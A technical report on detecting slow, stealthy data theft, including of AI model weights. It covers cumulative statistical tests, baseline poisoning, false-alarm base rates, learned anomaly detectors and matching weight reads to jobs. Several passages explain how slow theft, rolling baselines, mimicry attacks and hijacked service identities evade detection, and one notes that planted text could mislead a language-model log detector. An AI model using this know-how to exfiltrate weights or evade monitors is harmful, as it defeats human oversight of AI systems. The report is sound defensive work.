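Raising h reduces false alarms but modestly lengthens the detection delay. In SAS's table, raising h from 8 to 10 increases the time between false alarms from 737 to 2,072 days and the delay from 29 to 37 days. The trade-off is favourable because the time between false alarms grows at least exponentially with h, as *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) shows, while the delay grows roughly in proportion to h.

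None of this helps detect the theft of a single small file. A file of 100 megabytes is 0.02 standard deviations of one day's traffic. It raises the chance of a threshold alarm that day from 1 in 741 to about 1 in 694, and it adds 0.02 to a CUSUM score that has to reach 8 to trigger an alarm. Even if the defender knew which day to examine, no test of that day's volume could have a detection probability more than 0.8 percentage points above its false-alarm probability. For example, a test that flags 5 percent of clean days would flag at most 5.2 percent of days on which the file left.

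Volume tests on single hosts therefore can't detect the theft of most documents, passwords or keys. They would also miss the case Rinberg and colleagues describe, in which 10,000 servers each leak 100 megabytes, unless the defender pools the servers' traffic.

### Wald's sequential test

The CUSUM test grew out of Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in the 1940s. Wald's test compares two complete descriptions of the data, here "the mean is 100 GB" and "the mean is 102.5 GB". For each day, the defender calculates how much more probable that day's volume is under the second description than under the first. At 110 GB the ratio is about 2.4, and at 95 GB it is about 0.54. The defender adds up the logarithms of these ratios and stops when the total crosses either an upper limit, concluding that there is an intruder, or a lower limit, concluding that there is none.

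For a 1 percent chance of each error, the limits are about plus and minus 4.6, or odds of roughly 100 to 1. The total rises by an average of 0.125 a day with an intruder and falls by the same amount without one, so a decision takes just under 40 days on average. A test with its length fixed in advance would need 87 days for the same error rates. Among all tests with the same maximum error rates, this cumulative test has the shortest average duration whether or not there is an intruder. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) call this optimality "extraordinary" in *Beyond boundaries*, a survey of the field. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved this optimality in 1948 for independent, identically distributed data.

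The test suits a question with a fixed answer, such as whether a batch of shells is defective, but a data centre can be clean in March and compromised in June. If the defender stops at the lower limit in March, they will miss the theft in June. If they ignore the limit and keep adding, a clean year lowers the total to about −46, and an intrusion that starts then will have to continue for another year before the total returns to zero.

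Page's floor at zero removes this problem. In the example, the daily logarithm is 0.5 × (z − 0.25), so the CUSUM score with k = 0.25 is Wald's total in different units, restarted from zero whenever it would fall below zero. This is also why k is set to half the shift. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) summarises what later statisticians proved about CUSUM. When the defender knows the distributions of traffic with and without an intruder, no test with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay. The worst case covers every possible starting time and all possible traffic before it, which is appropriate for an intruder who may choose to begin after a quiet week.

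### Guarantees that hold however long one watches

A CUSUM test that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm, and its settings control only how often false alarms occur. For some alarms, a defender may want a stronger guarantee, such as at most a 1 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm. Statisticians use e-processes to provide this kind of guarantee.

An e-process works like the account of a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets every day against the claim that traffic is normal. If the claim is true, the bets are at best fair, so the gambler can't expect to end up with more than one unit, whatever the rule for stopping. Ville's inequality, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes as a "time-uniform generalization" of a basic bound in probability, guarantees that if traffic is normal, the chance of the account ever reaching 100 units is at most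 1 in 100. A defender can check the account every day, or every second, without weakening this guarantee.

On the invented host, the gambler could multiply the account each day by Wald's probability ratio. If the theft begins on the first day, the account reaches 100 after about 39 days on average. If it begins a year later, the account has by then shrunk almost to nothing, and the wait is again about a year longer. One way to fix this is to divide the initial unit equally among 3,650 smaller accounts, one for each day the theft could begin in the next ten years, and leave each account untouched until its day comes. The guarantee still holds for the total, and the average delay is at most about 105 days for any starting day in the decade.

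This is much longer than the CUSUM test's 29 days, mostly because this test allows fewer false alarms. A CUSUM test with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in ten years would take about 78 days. The full theft would take 400 days, so either test would raise an alarm well before it finished.

Shin and colleagues propose a compromise called an e-detector, which starts a new e-process at every step and adds them all up. Like a CUSUM test, it controls the average time between false alarms, but it doesn't limit the probability of ever raising one. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) explains the difference in terms of a budget, which is fixed for an e-process and grows steadily with time for an e-detector.

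These methods are attractive mainly because they can work without assuming that the data follow a bell curve or that days are independent. Shin and colleagues demonstrated this on eight seasons of basketball scores from the Cleveland Cavaliers. They assumed only that the team's average margin had been −1 point or worse and that no game would end with a margin above 80. Their detector, which they set to average at least 1,000 games between false alarms, fired during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. The method in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) also drops assumptions about the shape of the distribution, but it still typically assumes independent observations.

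A defender still has to describe normal behaviour correctly. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) apply an e-process to served answers and warn that a change in users' prompts or in the serving software may require new calibration. If the true mean rises to 102.5 GB for an innocent reason, the test accumulates evidence just as quickly as it would if an intrusion had caused the rise.

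### What breaks these tests

Cumulative tests also accumulate small errors. A 1 GB error in the defender's estimate of the mean hardly affects a threshold alarm at 115 GB, but a CUSUM test adds that gigabyte to the score every day.

If the defender estimates the mean from 30 days of traffic, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.9 GB. If it is too low by that amount, false alarms come about every 130 days instead of every 738. If it is too high by that amount, the 2.5 GB theft takes 58 days to detect instead of 29. More history reduces the error if the older traffic still resembles current traffic.

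Correlation between days also makes false alarms more frequent. Busy days tend to follow busy days, and a run of them raises the score as an intruder would. By a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.3 between one day and the next would cut the time between false alarms from two years to four or five months. The defender can raise h to compensate, but detecting an intrusion then takes longer.

Weekly cycles are the most regular form of dependence. If the host averages 104 GB on weekdays and 90 GB on weekend days, its overall mean is still 100 GB. But the score climbs by about 0.55 each weekday, and by Friday evening it is a third of the way to an alarm with no intruder present. The usual remedy is to compare each day only with earlier days of the same name, such as Mondays with Mondays. This leaves little history for each comparison, because eight weeks contain only eight Mondays, and a mean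 from eight days is uncertain by about 1.8 GB. The errors in the seven daily means partly cancel over a week. Public holidays and product launches follow no weekly pattern, so they need separate handling.

Growth is harder to handle. If traffic grows by 2 percent a month, it rises by 2.5 GB in less than six weeks, and a CUSUM test with a fixed baseline will probably fire within about two months. Many defenders would respond with a rolling baseline, such as the average of the previous 30 days.

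A rolling baseline gradually absorbs the theft. On the first day, the intruder's 2.5 GB is all above the baseline. After 15 days, half of the baseline period contains stolen traffic, so the excess falls to 1.25 GB, which the daily allowance k cancels exactly. On average, the CUSUM score rises by about 2 points before it starts to fall, short of the 8 needed for an alarm. After 30 days, the excess is zero. The intruder has taken 75 GB and can take the other 925 GB with no more risk of an alarm than on a clean host. Security researchers call this shift in the record of normal behaviour baseline poisoning, whether or not the intruder intends it.

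The defender has several remedies, each with its own cost:

- Delay the baseline, for instance by comparing today with the period from four to three months ago. The theft then stands out for at least three months. So does three months of growth, which at 2 percent a month is about 6 GB, so the defender has to estimate the growth and subtract it. An error in that estimate works like an error in the mean.
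- Freeze the baseline whenever the score is high, and let it change only after a person has approved the new level, much as RAND's fourth security level does for unfamiliar traffic. This costs staff time.
- Compare the host with others that do the same work. Growth, holidays and launches affect all of them and largely cancel out. The comparison fails if the intruder controls most of the group.
- Predict each day's volume from the work the host did. The token counts in the gateway log give the expected size of the answers.

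The last remedy looks the most promising for inference servers because it addresses the cause of the variation. If predictions from the gateway log reduce the unexplained variation from 5 GB to 1 GB a day, the same theft becomes a shift of 2.5 standard deviations. SAS's table gives a detection delay of about four days for a shift of that size, during which roughly 10 GB would be lost. The method would also reveal a leak that was present from the start, as long as the defender derives the expected size of an answer independently of the host's past traffic. It requires a gateway log that the intruder can't alter and an account of all other legitimate traffic, including backups, monitoring data and software updates. These figures are illustrative, and a company would have to measure how well it can predict its own traffic.

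### The base-rate problem

Even a detector with low error rates can produce alarms that are nearly all false. Suppose a system logs 10 million events a day, of which 10 are malicious, and a detector flags 99 percent of the malicious events and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It will raise about 10 true alarms and 10,000 false ones a day, so an analyst who opens an alarm at random has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding an intruder.

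This tends to surprise people because they think about the detector's accuracy and forget how rare intrusions are, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies the idea to computer security. Its example is a small hypothetical network with a few dozen users that produces a million log records a day. If there are two attempted intrusions a day and each leaves traces in ten records, only 1 record in 50,000 is malicious.

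He used Bayes' theorem to work out the probability that an alarm is real. In the notation of the theorem, with I for an intrusion and A for an alarm:

P(I given A) = P(I) × P(A given I) / [P(I) × P(A given I) + P(not I) × P(A given not I)]

With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 per record, about two thirds of alarms are real. If the detector catches only 70 percent of malicious records, that share drops to 58 percent. But if detection stays perfect and the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent of alarms are real. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness far more than its detection rate does, and he doubted that detectors of the time could reach 1 in 100,000 while catching half of all intrusions.

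Likewise, in the larger system, analysts would not notice the difference between catching all 10 malicious events and catching 99 percent of them. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 events to about 1 in a million.

Axelsson acknowledged that his probabilities were assumptions, and two attempted intrusions a day is probably too high for something as rare as weight theft. When intrusions are rarer, a smaller share of alarms are real. He also predicted that log volumes would grow faster than the number of intrusions, which seems right for companies that answer millions of requests a day. He believed that a low share of real alarms would teach a security officer to ignore all of them, even if there was time to investigate each one. Ignoring alarms "renders IDSs [intrusion-detection systems] useless", according to *Intrusion-Detection Policies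 for IT Security Breaches*, so the defender has to reduce the number of alarms, partly through better triage.

Cumulative tests help here because they replace millions of decisions about single events with one decision per host per day, but they still produce false alarms. A company that runs the example's CUSUM test on 10,000 hosts can expect about 14 false alarms a day. An intruder on one host would set off a true alarm after 29 days, and by then the analysts would have dealt with about 390 false ones.

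The company can set a much higher alarm threshold. With h at about 25, Siegmund's formula gives one false alarm a year across the whole fleet. The average detection delay rises to 96 days and the loss to about 240 GB, which is still less than a quarter of the model. However, an attacker taking a smaller copy of 100 GB would usually have finished by then.

This calculation depends heavily on the original assumptions, because such a strict test adds up baseline errors as well as evidence over several months. It also assumes the yearly false alarm affects one host at a time. But if a new product raises traffic by 2.5 GB on every host, all 10,000 scores will start to climb together.

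## How learned anomaly detectors perform on stealthy campaigns

A learned anomaly detector is software that tries to find unusual activity without a hand-written rule. It builds a baseline from past logs, scores each new piece of activity by how badly it fits, and raises an alarm when the score is high enough. Unlike a CUSUM test, it doesn't need a quantity to add up, such as gigabytes per day. It also doesn't need somebody to think of a rule in advance, as the State Department's rule on mail access did.

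Researchers have built three main families of learned anomaly detectors. Behaviour profiles describe one account, machine or internet domain at a time. Login graphs follow a person's movement from machine to machine. Provenance graphs show which program started another program, read a file or opened a connection. A login-graph detector has the strongest result so far. In a 13-month test, it found about 95 percent of the attacks, nearly all of which were simulated, and raised nine false alarms a day. Papers on provenance graphs often reported near-perfect scores, but most of those scores have not held up in re-evaluations from 2025 and 2026.

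### Behaviour profiles

Software builds a profile from weeks of logs about one account, host or domain. It reduces the logs to a handful of features, such as which machines an account reaches, at what hours, and how much data it moves. The model learns which values are usual, then scores each new day by how rare its values would be under the old pattern. A score above a threshold raises an alarm.

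A profile can catch a very small intrusion if the intruder does something the account has never done before, but people often do new things for good reasons. *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) describes an early test of a model that looked for accounts that had accessed an unusual set of machines. The model caught 28 percent of the compromised accounts and wrongly flagged one user in 800. Later systems used neural networks to find clusters of suspicious logins and caught 80 to 90 percent of staged attacks, with false-alarm rates between 0.9 and 10 percent. If those rates apply to single logins, 4,000 logins a day would produce at least 36 false alarms.

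Profiles of internet domains seem to work better against one kind of slow leak. An intruder can hide data in the names that a machine looks up through DNS, the system that translates names such as example.com into network addresses. Companies usually leave DNS open because their staff need it to use the internet. In *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol* (2017), Nadler, Aminov and Shabtai distinguished fast tunnelling tools from malware that leaks a little at a time. The slow malware had used domains that its operators registered only for the campaign, so the researchers collected DNS logs over a period long enough for the slow traffic to stand out.

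The method was tested on tunnelling tools and on simulated traffic from known malware, with a reported false-positive rate below 0.002 percent, or fewer than 20 false alarms per million domains judged. Its long collection period is a drawback. *Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection and Prevention* (2023) notes that a method that analyses logs after the fact can let a lot of data out before the alarm, and proposes a real-time method instead. For an AI company, DNS exfiltration is mostly a risk to small secrets. A looked-up name can hold at most 255 bytes, so a 32-byte key fits in one query, while a terabyte of weights would need about four billion.

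### Many quiet sources at one site

Profiling each source separately fails when every source does very little. *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing* (Javed and Paxson, 2013) studies this problem for SSH, a standard way of logging in to a remote machine. Attackers constantly guess SSH passwords, and a simple threshold catches anyone who guesses quickly. But in one campaign that Norwegian decoy servers recorded in 2009 and 2010, 4,158 machines made an average of ten attempts each over 78 days, about as many as a forgetful employee might make.

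Javed and Paxson counted failed logins across a whole site rather than on single machines. They used eight years of login data from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which had over 4,000 SSH users. After removing attackers who guessed passwords rapidly, they grouped the remaining password logins into blocks of 100 and found that about 7 in each block normally failed. They ran a CUSUM test on the number of failures per block, tuned to detect an attack that added ten failures per block. They calculated that the test would detect such an attack after about five blocks, or one day at this site, and would average two false alarms a year, or 16 over the whole period. When they ran it on the data after removing the attacks as well as they could, it produced 12 false alarms.

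The calculation came close because the model of normal login failures allowed for correlation between them. Someone who has forgotten a password fails several times in a row.

The detector found dozens of distributed attacks, a few of which had succeeded. One large campaign lasted about six weeks. According to Javed and Paxson, a detector that judged each machine separately would have missed all of these attacks. The study cannot give a detection rate because nobody knows how many attacks the test missed. With the settings used, an attack that adds fewer than five failures per block, or about 25 guesses a day across the site, lowers the score on average and would rarely trigger an alarm.

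Working out which machines belonged to an attack took a lot of manual analysis. In *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts*, Ghiëtte, Griffioen and Doerr (2019) later tried to make this easier by identifying the attackers' software, assuming that an attacker will probably run the same tool on every machine.

### Login graphs

An intruder who takes over an ordinary employee's laptop usually has to move to other machines to reach anything valuable. Security teams call this lateral movement. A login graph represents each machine as a point and each login as an arrow from one machine to another, labeled with its time and account name.

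Earlier detectors of this kind raised an alarm at rare arrows. At Dropbox, the file-storage company where Ho and colleagues tested their system, an alarm on every login along a route with no recent history would have fired over 24,000 times. Their system, Hopper, therefore looks for a particular story in the graph, in these steps:

1. The input is the record of successful logins between the company's own machines. Filters remove printing jobs, routine automation and other logins that give nobody real access.
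2. For each login, Hopper works backwards through recent logins to infer the path it belongs to and the person who started that path.
3. It keeps paths on which somebody switched to another person's credentials and reached a machine that their own credentials could not open.
4. If the switch is clear, Hopper raises an alarm. If the logs leave doubt about who was acting, it scores the path by how rarely people have used its routes and compares the score with the most suspicious paths of the previous month. A setting of five alarms a day limits how many of these doubtful paths reach an analyst.

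The researchers tested Hopper on 15 months of Dropbox data covering 634 accounts and 2,327 machines. Dropbox knew of no real lateral movement in that time, so they added 326 simulated attacks to the one attack carried out by Dropbox's red team, employees who break in to test the defences. Hopper found 309 of the 327 attacks and raised 3,560 false alarms in 396 days, about nine a day. The best earlier system raised almost eight times as many false alarms, about 70 a day, when finding the same number of attacks.

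The simulated intruders had four levels of stealth. Some used only routes that legitimate users had already taken, and some used stolen credentials only on machines where the owner of the credentials had recently been active. Hopper found 38 of the 41 attacks that did both. It missed 18 attacks in total. Nine were missed because of errors in the company's records, such as a wrong owner for a laptop. In the other nine, the intruder used only routes that the legitimate user had taken on at least three earlier days.

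These results are good, and the red-team attack makes them more believable because the researchers fixed Hopper's design before they examined that attack. Hopper ranked it as the most suspicious path of its day. But one real exercise is a small sample, and the simulated attackers knew nothing about the detector. The stealth levels varied the route and the credentials but not the pace. Hopper connects logins only within a limited number of hours, so the test is weak evidence of how well it would detect an intruder who waits a week between moves.

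Hopper's filters would also be a problem on a model-serving system. At Dropbox, they removed about 16 million automated logins over some 30 routes that the security team had approved for exclusion. Most were for low-privilege jobs such as copying files between servers. On inference servers, most operations, including fetching the weights, run under service identities. If one were hijacked and stayed on its approved route, the filters would remove its logins before they reached the detector.

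### Provenance graphs

A provenance graph records activity inside a machine. Its points are processes (running programs), files and network connections, and its arrows are the operations between them, such as "read", "write", "start" and "connect". If an archiving program on an inference server reads the weights file and then connects to an unknown address, the graph links the two steps, even though each alone might look like maintenance.

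*Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025) describes how Velox, one of the simplest recent detectors, learns from such a graph. For each arrow, Velox converts the text attached to both ends (file paths, command lines and network addresses) to numbers, so that similar names get similar numbers. A small neural network then predicts which kind of operation connects the two ends. The network has trained only on normal activity, so it should predict familiar operations well and strange ones badly, and the size of its error is the anomaly score. Velox sets the alarm threshold using scores from a separate stretch of data, then flags the points at both ends of any arrow that scores above it.

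Most other systems use graph neural networks, which also consider each point's neighbours and sometimes the order of events. These networks need more memory and computing time, but researchers hope they will recognise an attack from its pattern of activity even when every program involved has a familiar name.

Researchers usually test these detectors on data from DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. In its Transparent Computing programme, a red team attacked machines while software recorded almost everything that happened on them. The most popular datasets date from 2018. Researchers have repeatedly reported detection rates close to 100 percent on this data.

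Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson had already given reasons to doubt such numbers in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), which argued that intrusion detection is an unusually bad fit for machine learning. Learning systems are good at recognising things that resemble their training examples, as a spam filter does, but an anomaly detector has to recognise things it has never seen. Normal traffic also varies enormously, errors have serious consequences, and unusual activity is not necessarily malicious. They also warned that realistic test data was very hard to get. Hopper, which Paxson co-wrote, partly addresses this argument by starting from what an attacker must do and using rarity only to settle doubtful cases.

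### The 2025 re-evaluation

Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, rebuilt eight leading provenance detectors in one framework to compare them fairly. They concluded that none was ready for practical use and listed nine shortcomings. Some papers had tuned their own system carefully but left its competitors at default settings. Some systems had trained part of the model on test data. Results also varied a lot between runs of the same system with the same settings, and reporting only a single run can hide this variation.

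The labels did even more to inflate the scores. To score a detector, researchers need to know which points in the graph belong to the attack. Bilot and Pasquier found three common shortcuts:

- Labelling every point within two steps of a known malicious one
- Labelling everything in the same batch or time window as the attack
- Labelling everything that descends from the attack's starting point

All three count much harmless activity as malicious. Suppose a time window contains 10,000 points, 50 of which belong to the attack. A detector that flags the entire window gets a perfect score if the researchers labelled the whole window malicious, but if they labelled only the 50 attack points, 99.5 percent of what it flagged is wrong. Either way, an analyst has to search all 10,000 points to find the attack. When Bilot and Pasquier's team checked the DARPA data by hand, they found between 41 and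 123 malicious points per dataset, where earlier work had labelled thousands.

With these stricter labels, Velox matched the best systems on five of seven DARPA datasets. On the Cadets dataset, only Velox and Orthrus found all three attacks with few false alarms. Orthrus is a more complex detector that the same research group introduced in *ORTHRUS* (2025). It needed far more time and memory than Velox. The group has an interest in both systems doing well, but it released its framework, *PIDSMaker*, so others can repeat the comparison.

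Surprisingly, file names, command lines and addresses were enough to find attacks that were supposed to be stealthy. Bilot and Pasquier were also surprised, and they suspect the datasets explain the result. They cite work showing that the DARPA datasets contain artificial background activity and conspicuous attacks, which make detection easier than it is for an analyst in practice.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

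Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues tested this suspicion in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (August 2026). They set every threshold before looking at the test period, using the highest score any harmless process had received in earlier data. They also added a crude baseline, an allowlist that flags any process whose program name or path did not appear during training.

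The table gives two measures for four DARPA datasets. Attack detection precision is 1 when a detector can find every attack without false alarms, and it gives full credit for one correct point per attack. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of flagged processes that belong to an attack and recall is the share of attack processes that the detector flags. The learned systems were Velox, Orthrus, an older system called Magic, and Theseus, which Guerra and colleagues built.

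| Dataset | Attack detection precision, Orthrus | Attack detection precision, Velox | Best F1 of any learned system | F1 of the allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.007 (Velox) | 0.021 |
| FiveDirections | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.006 |
| Trace | 0.020 | 0.105 | 0.008 (Theseus) | 0.107 |
| Theia | 0.010 | 0.51 | 0.251 (Theseus) | 0.273 |

The good results for Orthrus and Velox on Cadets mostly held up, since both can still draw attention to the attacks. On the other three datasets their scores fell far below near-perfect, and the allowlist had the best F1 on all four. Part of the drop may come from differences in method, because Guerra and colleagues used another set of labels, scored only processes, and switched off a step in Orthrus that relied on the full set of test scores.

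Even the allowlist performs poorly. On Theia it found about 60 percent of the attack processes, with four to five false flags for each correct one. On FiveDirections, 997 of every 1,000 processes it flagged were harmless. An intruder who uses only programs already installed on the machine would avoid it. Its success mainly shows that a model can score well on this data without having learned anything about behaviour.

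Choosing a threshold after seeing the test data can greatly improve a detector's reported score. Lowering Theseus's threshold to 60 percent of the planned level would have raised its F1 on Theia from 0.25 to 0.62, well above the allowlist's. Guerra and colleagues report this as a sensitivity check, not as their result, because a defender could not have known to choose 60 percent.

They also found that nearly 225,000 processes in Cadets share 130 different command lines. In FiveDirections, only about 3 percent of processes have a command line at all, and the recording has gaps of up to eight and a half days. Theia has the most complete text and is the only dataset where a more elaborate model clearly beat the other learned ones. More elaborate models may still be worth using where the logs are good, but one dataset is weak evidence for that.

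### Real company machines

In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested five provenance detectors on machines belonging to customers of a large technology company's security services, instead of on the DARPA data. The tests included two real attacks. In one, intruders mined cryptocurrency on over 2,000 cloud servers, downloaded their software through an anonymous network and encoded their commands to hide what they did. In the other, an intruder had been stealing information from a Windows machine since before anyone installed a detector, so the training data contained the attack.

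For each attack, the detectors were trained on four days of logs from one machine and then tested on a single day. The results are averages over ten runs.

| Detector | Mining attack: share of malicious items found | Mining attack: false alarms that day | Information theft: malicious items found | Information theft: false alarms that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodlink | 86% | 39,830 | 11.4 of 12 | 1,543 |
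| Magic | 39% | 116,374 | 3.1 of 16 | 7,200 |
| Kairos | 2% | 28,302 | 2 of 16 | 5,320 |
| Flash | 0.4% | 9,668 | 4 of 16 | 6,122 |
| Orthrus | 0.03% | 9 | 0 of 16 | 16 |

The information theft is the closest published test to the slow intrusions this report covers, and four of the five detectors largely failed it. Nodlink did well because it uses the text of command lines and the attack was still rare in its training data. A detector can therefore sometimes catch an attack that is already in its training data, although an intruder who had been more active during those four days might have looked normal. Nodlink also raised over 1,500 false alarms from one machine in one day, whereas Hopper raised nine for all of Dropbox.

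The work is somewhat less than those counts suggest, because a program that runs a thousand times is counted as a thousand processes. When Xiao and colleagues grouped Nodlink's output for the mining attack by distinct program, about 39,800 false alarms became 321, alongside 112 real ones. An analyst could review those alarms in a day or two, but they come from only one machine, and the company's services cover thousands.

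Most of the detectors handled changing activity poorly. On a machine whose user did new things every day, three of the five flagged more than 23 percent of harmless items in a week without any attack. One false alarm came from someone downloading many images during an online meeting. In the DARPA data, 96 percent of processes behave mostly as they did before, compared with about 65 percent on a real machine the researchers examined. Grouping similar processes and dismissing the common groups cut Nodlink's false-alarm rate from about 25 percent to about 10 percent.

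Detectors were also substantially less accurate when trained on one machine and tested on another, which is a problem for a company that wants to train one detector and use it on all its servers.

The researchers in this study ran every detector with its original settings, so better tuning might have helped, especially for Orthrus, which flagged very little. They also used hand-written rules to find the attacks in the first place, so the test cannot show whether a learned detector would catch intrusions that rules miss, which is the main reason to want one.

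### Language models as log detectors

Nodlink's success suggests that the meaning of log text is useful for detection, and language models are good at interpreting text. LogBERT, an older system, applied a related kind of neural network to logs but learned only which entries normally occur together. A modern language model has also learned from its general training what a mining program is, so in principle it can recognise an attack without first learning what is normal on a given machine.

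In one example, Xiao and colleagues gave a language model an encoded command from the mining attack. The model decoded it, explained it step by step, and identified a known mining script and the address of the attackers' server. *SoK: Knowledge is All You Need* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes using language models to supply provenance detectors with outside knowledge about attacks, so that the detectors need less manual work.

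One worked example is not enough to measure how often such a model would be wrong, and people already knew that the command in it was malicious. A proper test would also run the model on a normal day's logs. The machine in the mining attack produced about 258,000 items in a day, so even one mistake per thousand would mean about 258 false alarms. Using a language model also adds a new weakness, because intruders write their own commands and could include text meant to mislead it. For now, there is better support for using language models to sort alarms that other detectors have raised, as Hugging Face did in July 2026.

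### Intruders who imitate normal behaviour

None of the attacks described so far were designed to defeat the particular detector under test. In 2023, Goyal and colleagues tested provenance detectors against attacks disguised as normal activity. *ProvAgent* (2026) describes three well-known systems, StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector, as highly vulnerable to this kind of imitation. The survey *SoK: Timestamps Are Not a Time Model* (October 2026) describes a test in which imitation got past every graph-based detector without changing what the attack achieved. It also cites an analysis of a public collection of hand-written rules, in which small changes to a command avoided many of the rules.

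Developers of newer detectors reply that the weakness was in older designs, which often judged a large part of the graph at once, so harmless activity could dilute the attack. The system in *ProvAgent* learns what each kind of program is supposed to do, and activity that doesn't fit makes a program look more suspicious. Its scores stayed stable when its developers tested it on Cadets with Goyal and colleagues' published attack. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) repeats the test on a detector that combines several views of each point. That detector's scores dropped modestly, but the attacks stayed visible. The survey mentions two more defences, one of which ties each event to its root cause.

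The replies make a reasonable case that detectors judging small pieces of the graph are harder to fool. But both tests used an attack developed against other detectors, and an attacker who knew how the new ones worked would try something else. In both cases, the developers were testing their own system. Cadets is also a poor dataset for measuring imitation, because normal behaviour in it consists largely of a few repetitive commands. Guerra and colleagues note more generally that an attack on a detector may only exploit flaws in the dataset, in which case neither its success nor its failure shows much about a real network.

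Hopper is partly protected against intruders who imitate normal logins, because they still have to reach a machine that their first victim could not access. However, it missed nine stealthy attacks.

### No public data from model-serving systems

None of the public datasets in these studies contains an intrusion into a system that serves AI models. The DARPA sets record staged attacks on ordinary computers, as does ATLASv2, which covers Windows machines. The login studies used private records from a research laboratory and a file-storage company. Hugging Face's published timeline of the July 2026 intrusion is more relevant, but it covers the agents' actions rather than the normal activity around them, which is needed to measure a detector's false-alarm rate.

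Any estimate of how these detectors would perform on inference servers is therefore extrapolated from other networks. They may well perform better there, because an inference server's work is so predictable that an unfamiliar program should stand out, and even an allowlist might work well. They are likely to perform much worse on research clusters, where researchers constantly run new code, like the user whose machine set off so many false alarms.

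Provenance graphs would not reveal model weights hidden inside ordinary answers, because they would show the same process, file, and gateway as in normal operation.

A company could get better evidence by repeating the most convincing part of the Hopper study on its own servers. It would freeze the detector's design and thresholds, have a red team attack slowly for several months, and then count the alarms.

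## Monitoring who and what reads the weights

A company decides when each server starts and which version of the model it loads, so it can identify normal reads of the weights without a learned detector. These reads are also rare compared with user requests. A service that answers ten million requests a day may start only a few dozen servers in that time, each on a schedule and under a service identity that the company created for the purpose.

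Software can check every read of the weights against a record of the job that needed it. A read with no such record triggers an alarm, however little data it took. This removes most of the advantage of stealing the weights slowly, since a thief who takes a hundred small pieces leaves a hundred unexplained reads. But the check needs complete logs, and it can't catch a person or program that has a legitimate reason to read the weights and then misuses them.

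### Matching a read to a job

The match needs four logs, and they have to share enough fields for software to join them.

| Log | What an entry shows | Fields needed for the match |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Someone read a file | Identity, machine, file and version, bytes sent (ideally which bytes), time |
| Key service | Someone requested a decryption key | Identity, machine, key, the files it protects, time |
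| Model registry | Which files make up an approved version | Version, file names, sizes, checksums, approver |
| Deployment and training | Why a machine needed the weights | Job number, machine, identity, model version, planned start and end |

The matching could work like this:

1. Combine the requests into sessions. If a server fetches a one-terabyte file in pieces of 64 megabytes, the storage log gains about 15,600 entries, so the software groups everything that one identity read on one machine at about the same time.
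2. Look up the files in the registry to find which model version they belong to and how many bytes a complete load should take.
3. Search the deployment and training records for a job that was due to load that version on that machine, under that identity, at that time.
4. Look for a matching request in the key service's log. If there is none, the server may simply have kept an earlier key, but somebody could also be collecting encrypted files in the hope of getting the key later.
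5. Subtract the bytes that the job needed. Whatever is left over is unexplained.

The job number is the most useful field to share. If the deployment software issues a short-lived credential for each job and the storage log records it, the match is exact. Without that credential, matching has to rely on times and machine names, and there will be errors when two clocks are out of sync or a new server is given an old one's address.

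Grouping the requests also reduces false alarms. A company that starts 20 servers a day would have about 310,000 read requests to match. If one in 10,000 failed to match for harmless reasons, analysts would get about 31 false alarms a day. With one decision per server start, even a failure rate of one in a hundred would produce one false alarm every five days.

### One percent a night

Suppose this company keeps its one-terabyte model in a single file. Servers start 20 times on an average day, so daily reads average 20 terabytes, with a standard deviation of 3 terabytes. An intruder has taken over a genuine service identity and reads 1 percent of the file, or 10 gigabytes, each night at 3 a.m. for 100 nights.

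No test of total read volume would detect an intruder who copies a terabyte of weights over 100 nights. Each night's read of 10 gigabytes adds only 0.05 percent to the day's total. Even a CUSUM test, which adds up small deviations over time, would fail, because random variation in the total over 100 days is about 30 terabytes.

Matching each read to a server start exposes the theft on the first night, because no server was starting at three o'clock to account for the 10 gigabytes. If the software runs once a day, it raises an alarm within 24 hours, when the intruder has 1 percent of the file.

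Such a strict rule may raise too many false alarms for a security team, because downloads fail halfway and test programs read the start of a file to check that it is there. But if the team sets the software to ignore unexplained reads below 2 percent of a file, it will miss all of the intruder's reads.

The team can fix this by keeping a record for each file of every part that anyone has read without explanation. Failed downloads mostly restart from the beginning, so they cover the same part again and the total hardly grows, but a thief needs a new part every night. If the alarm fires when the unexplained parts reach 10 percent of the file, a thief taking 1 percent a night triggers it on the tenth night. A thief taking 0.1 percent a night would not trigger it until the hundredth night, but would have no more of the file by then.

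The map of byte ranges read from a weight file must keep its records for a long time. If it dropped everything older than 30 days, a thief who copied 3 percent of the file every 30 days would never show more than 3 percent coverage and could finish undetected. There is little reason to delete old records, because a list of byte ranges takes up almost no space. Each file should also have a single map covering all accounts, so that small reads by ten identities still add up.

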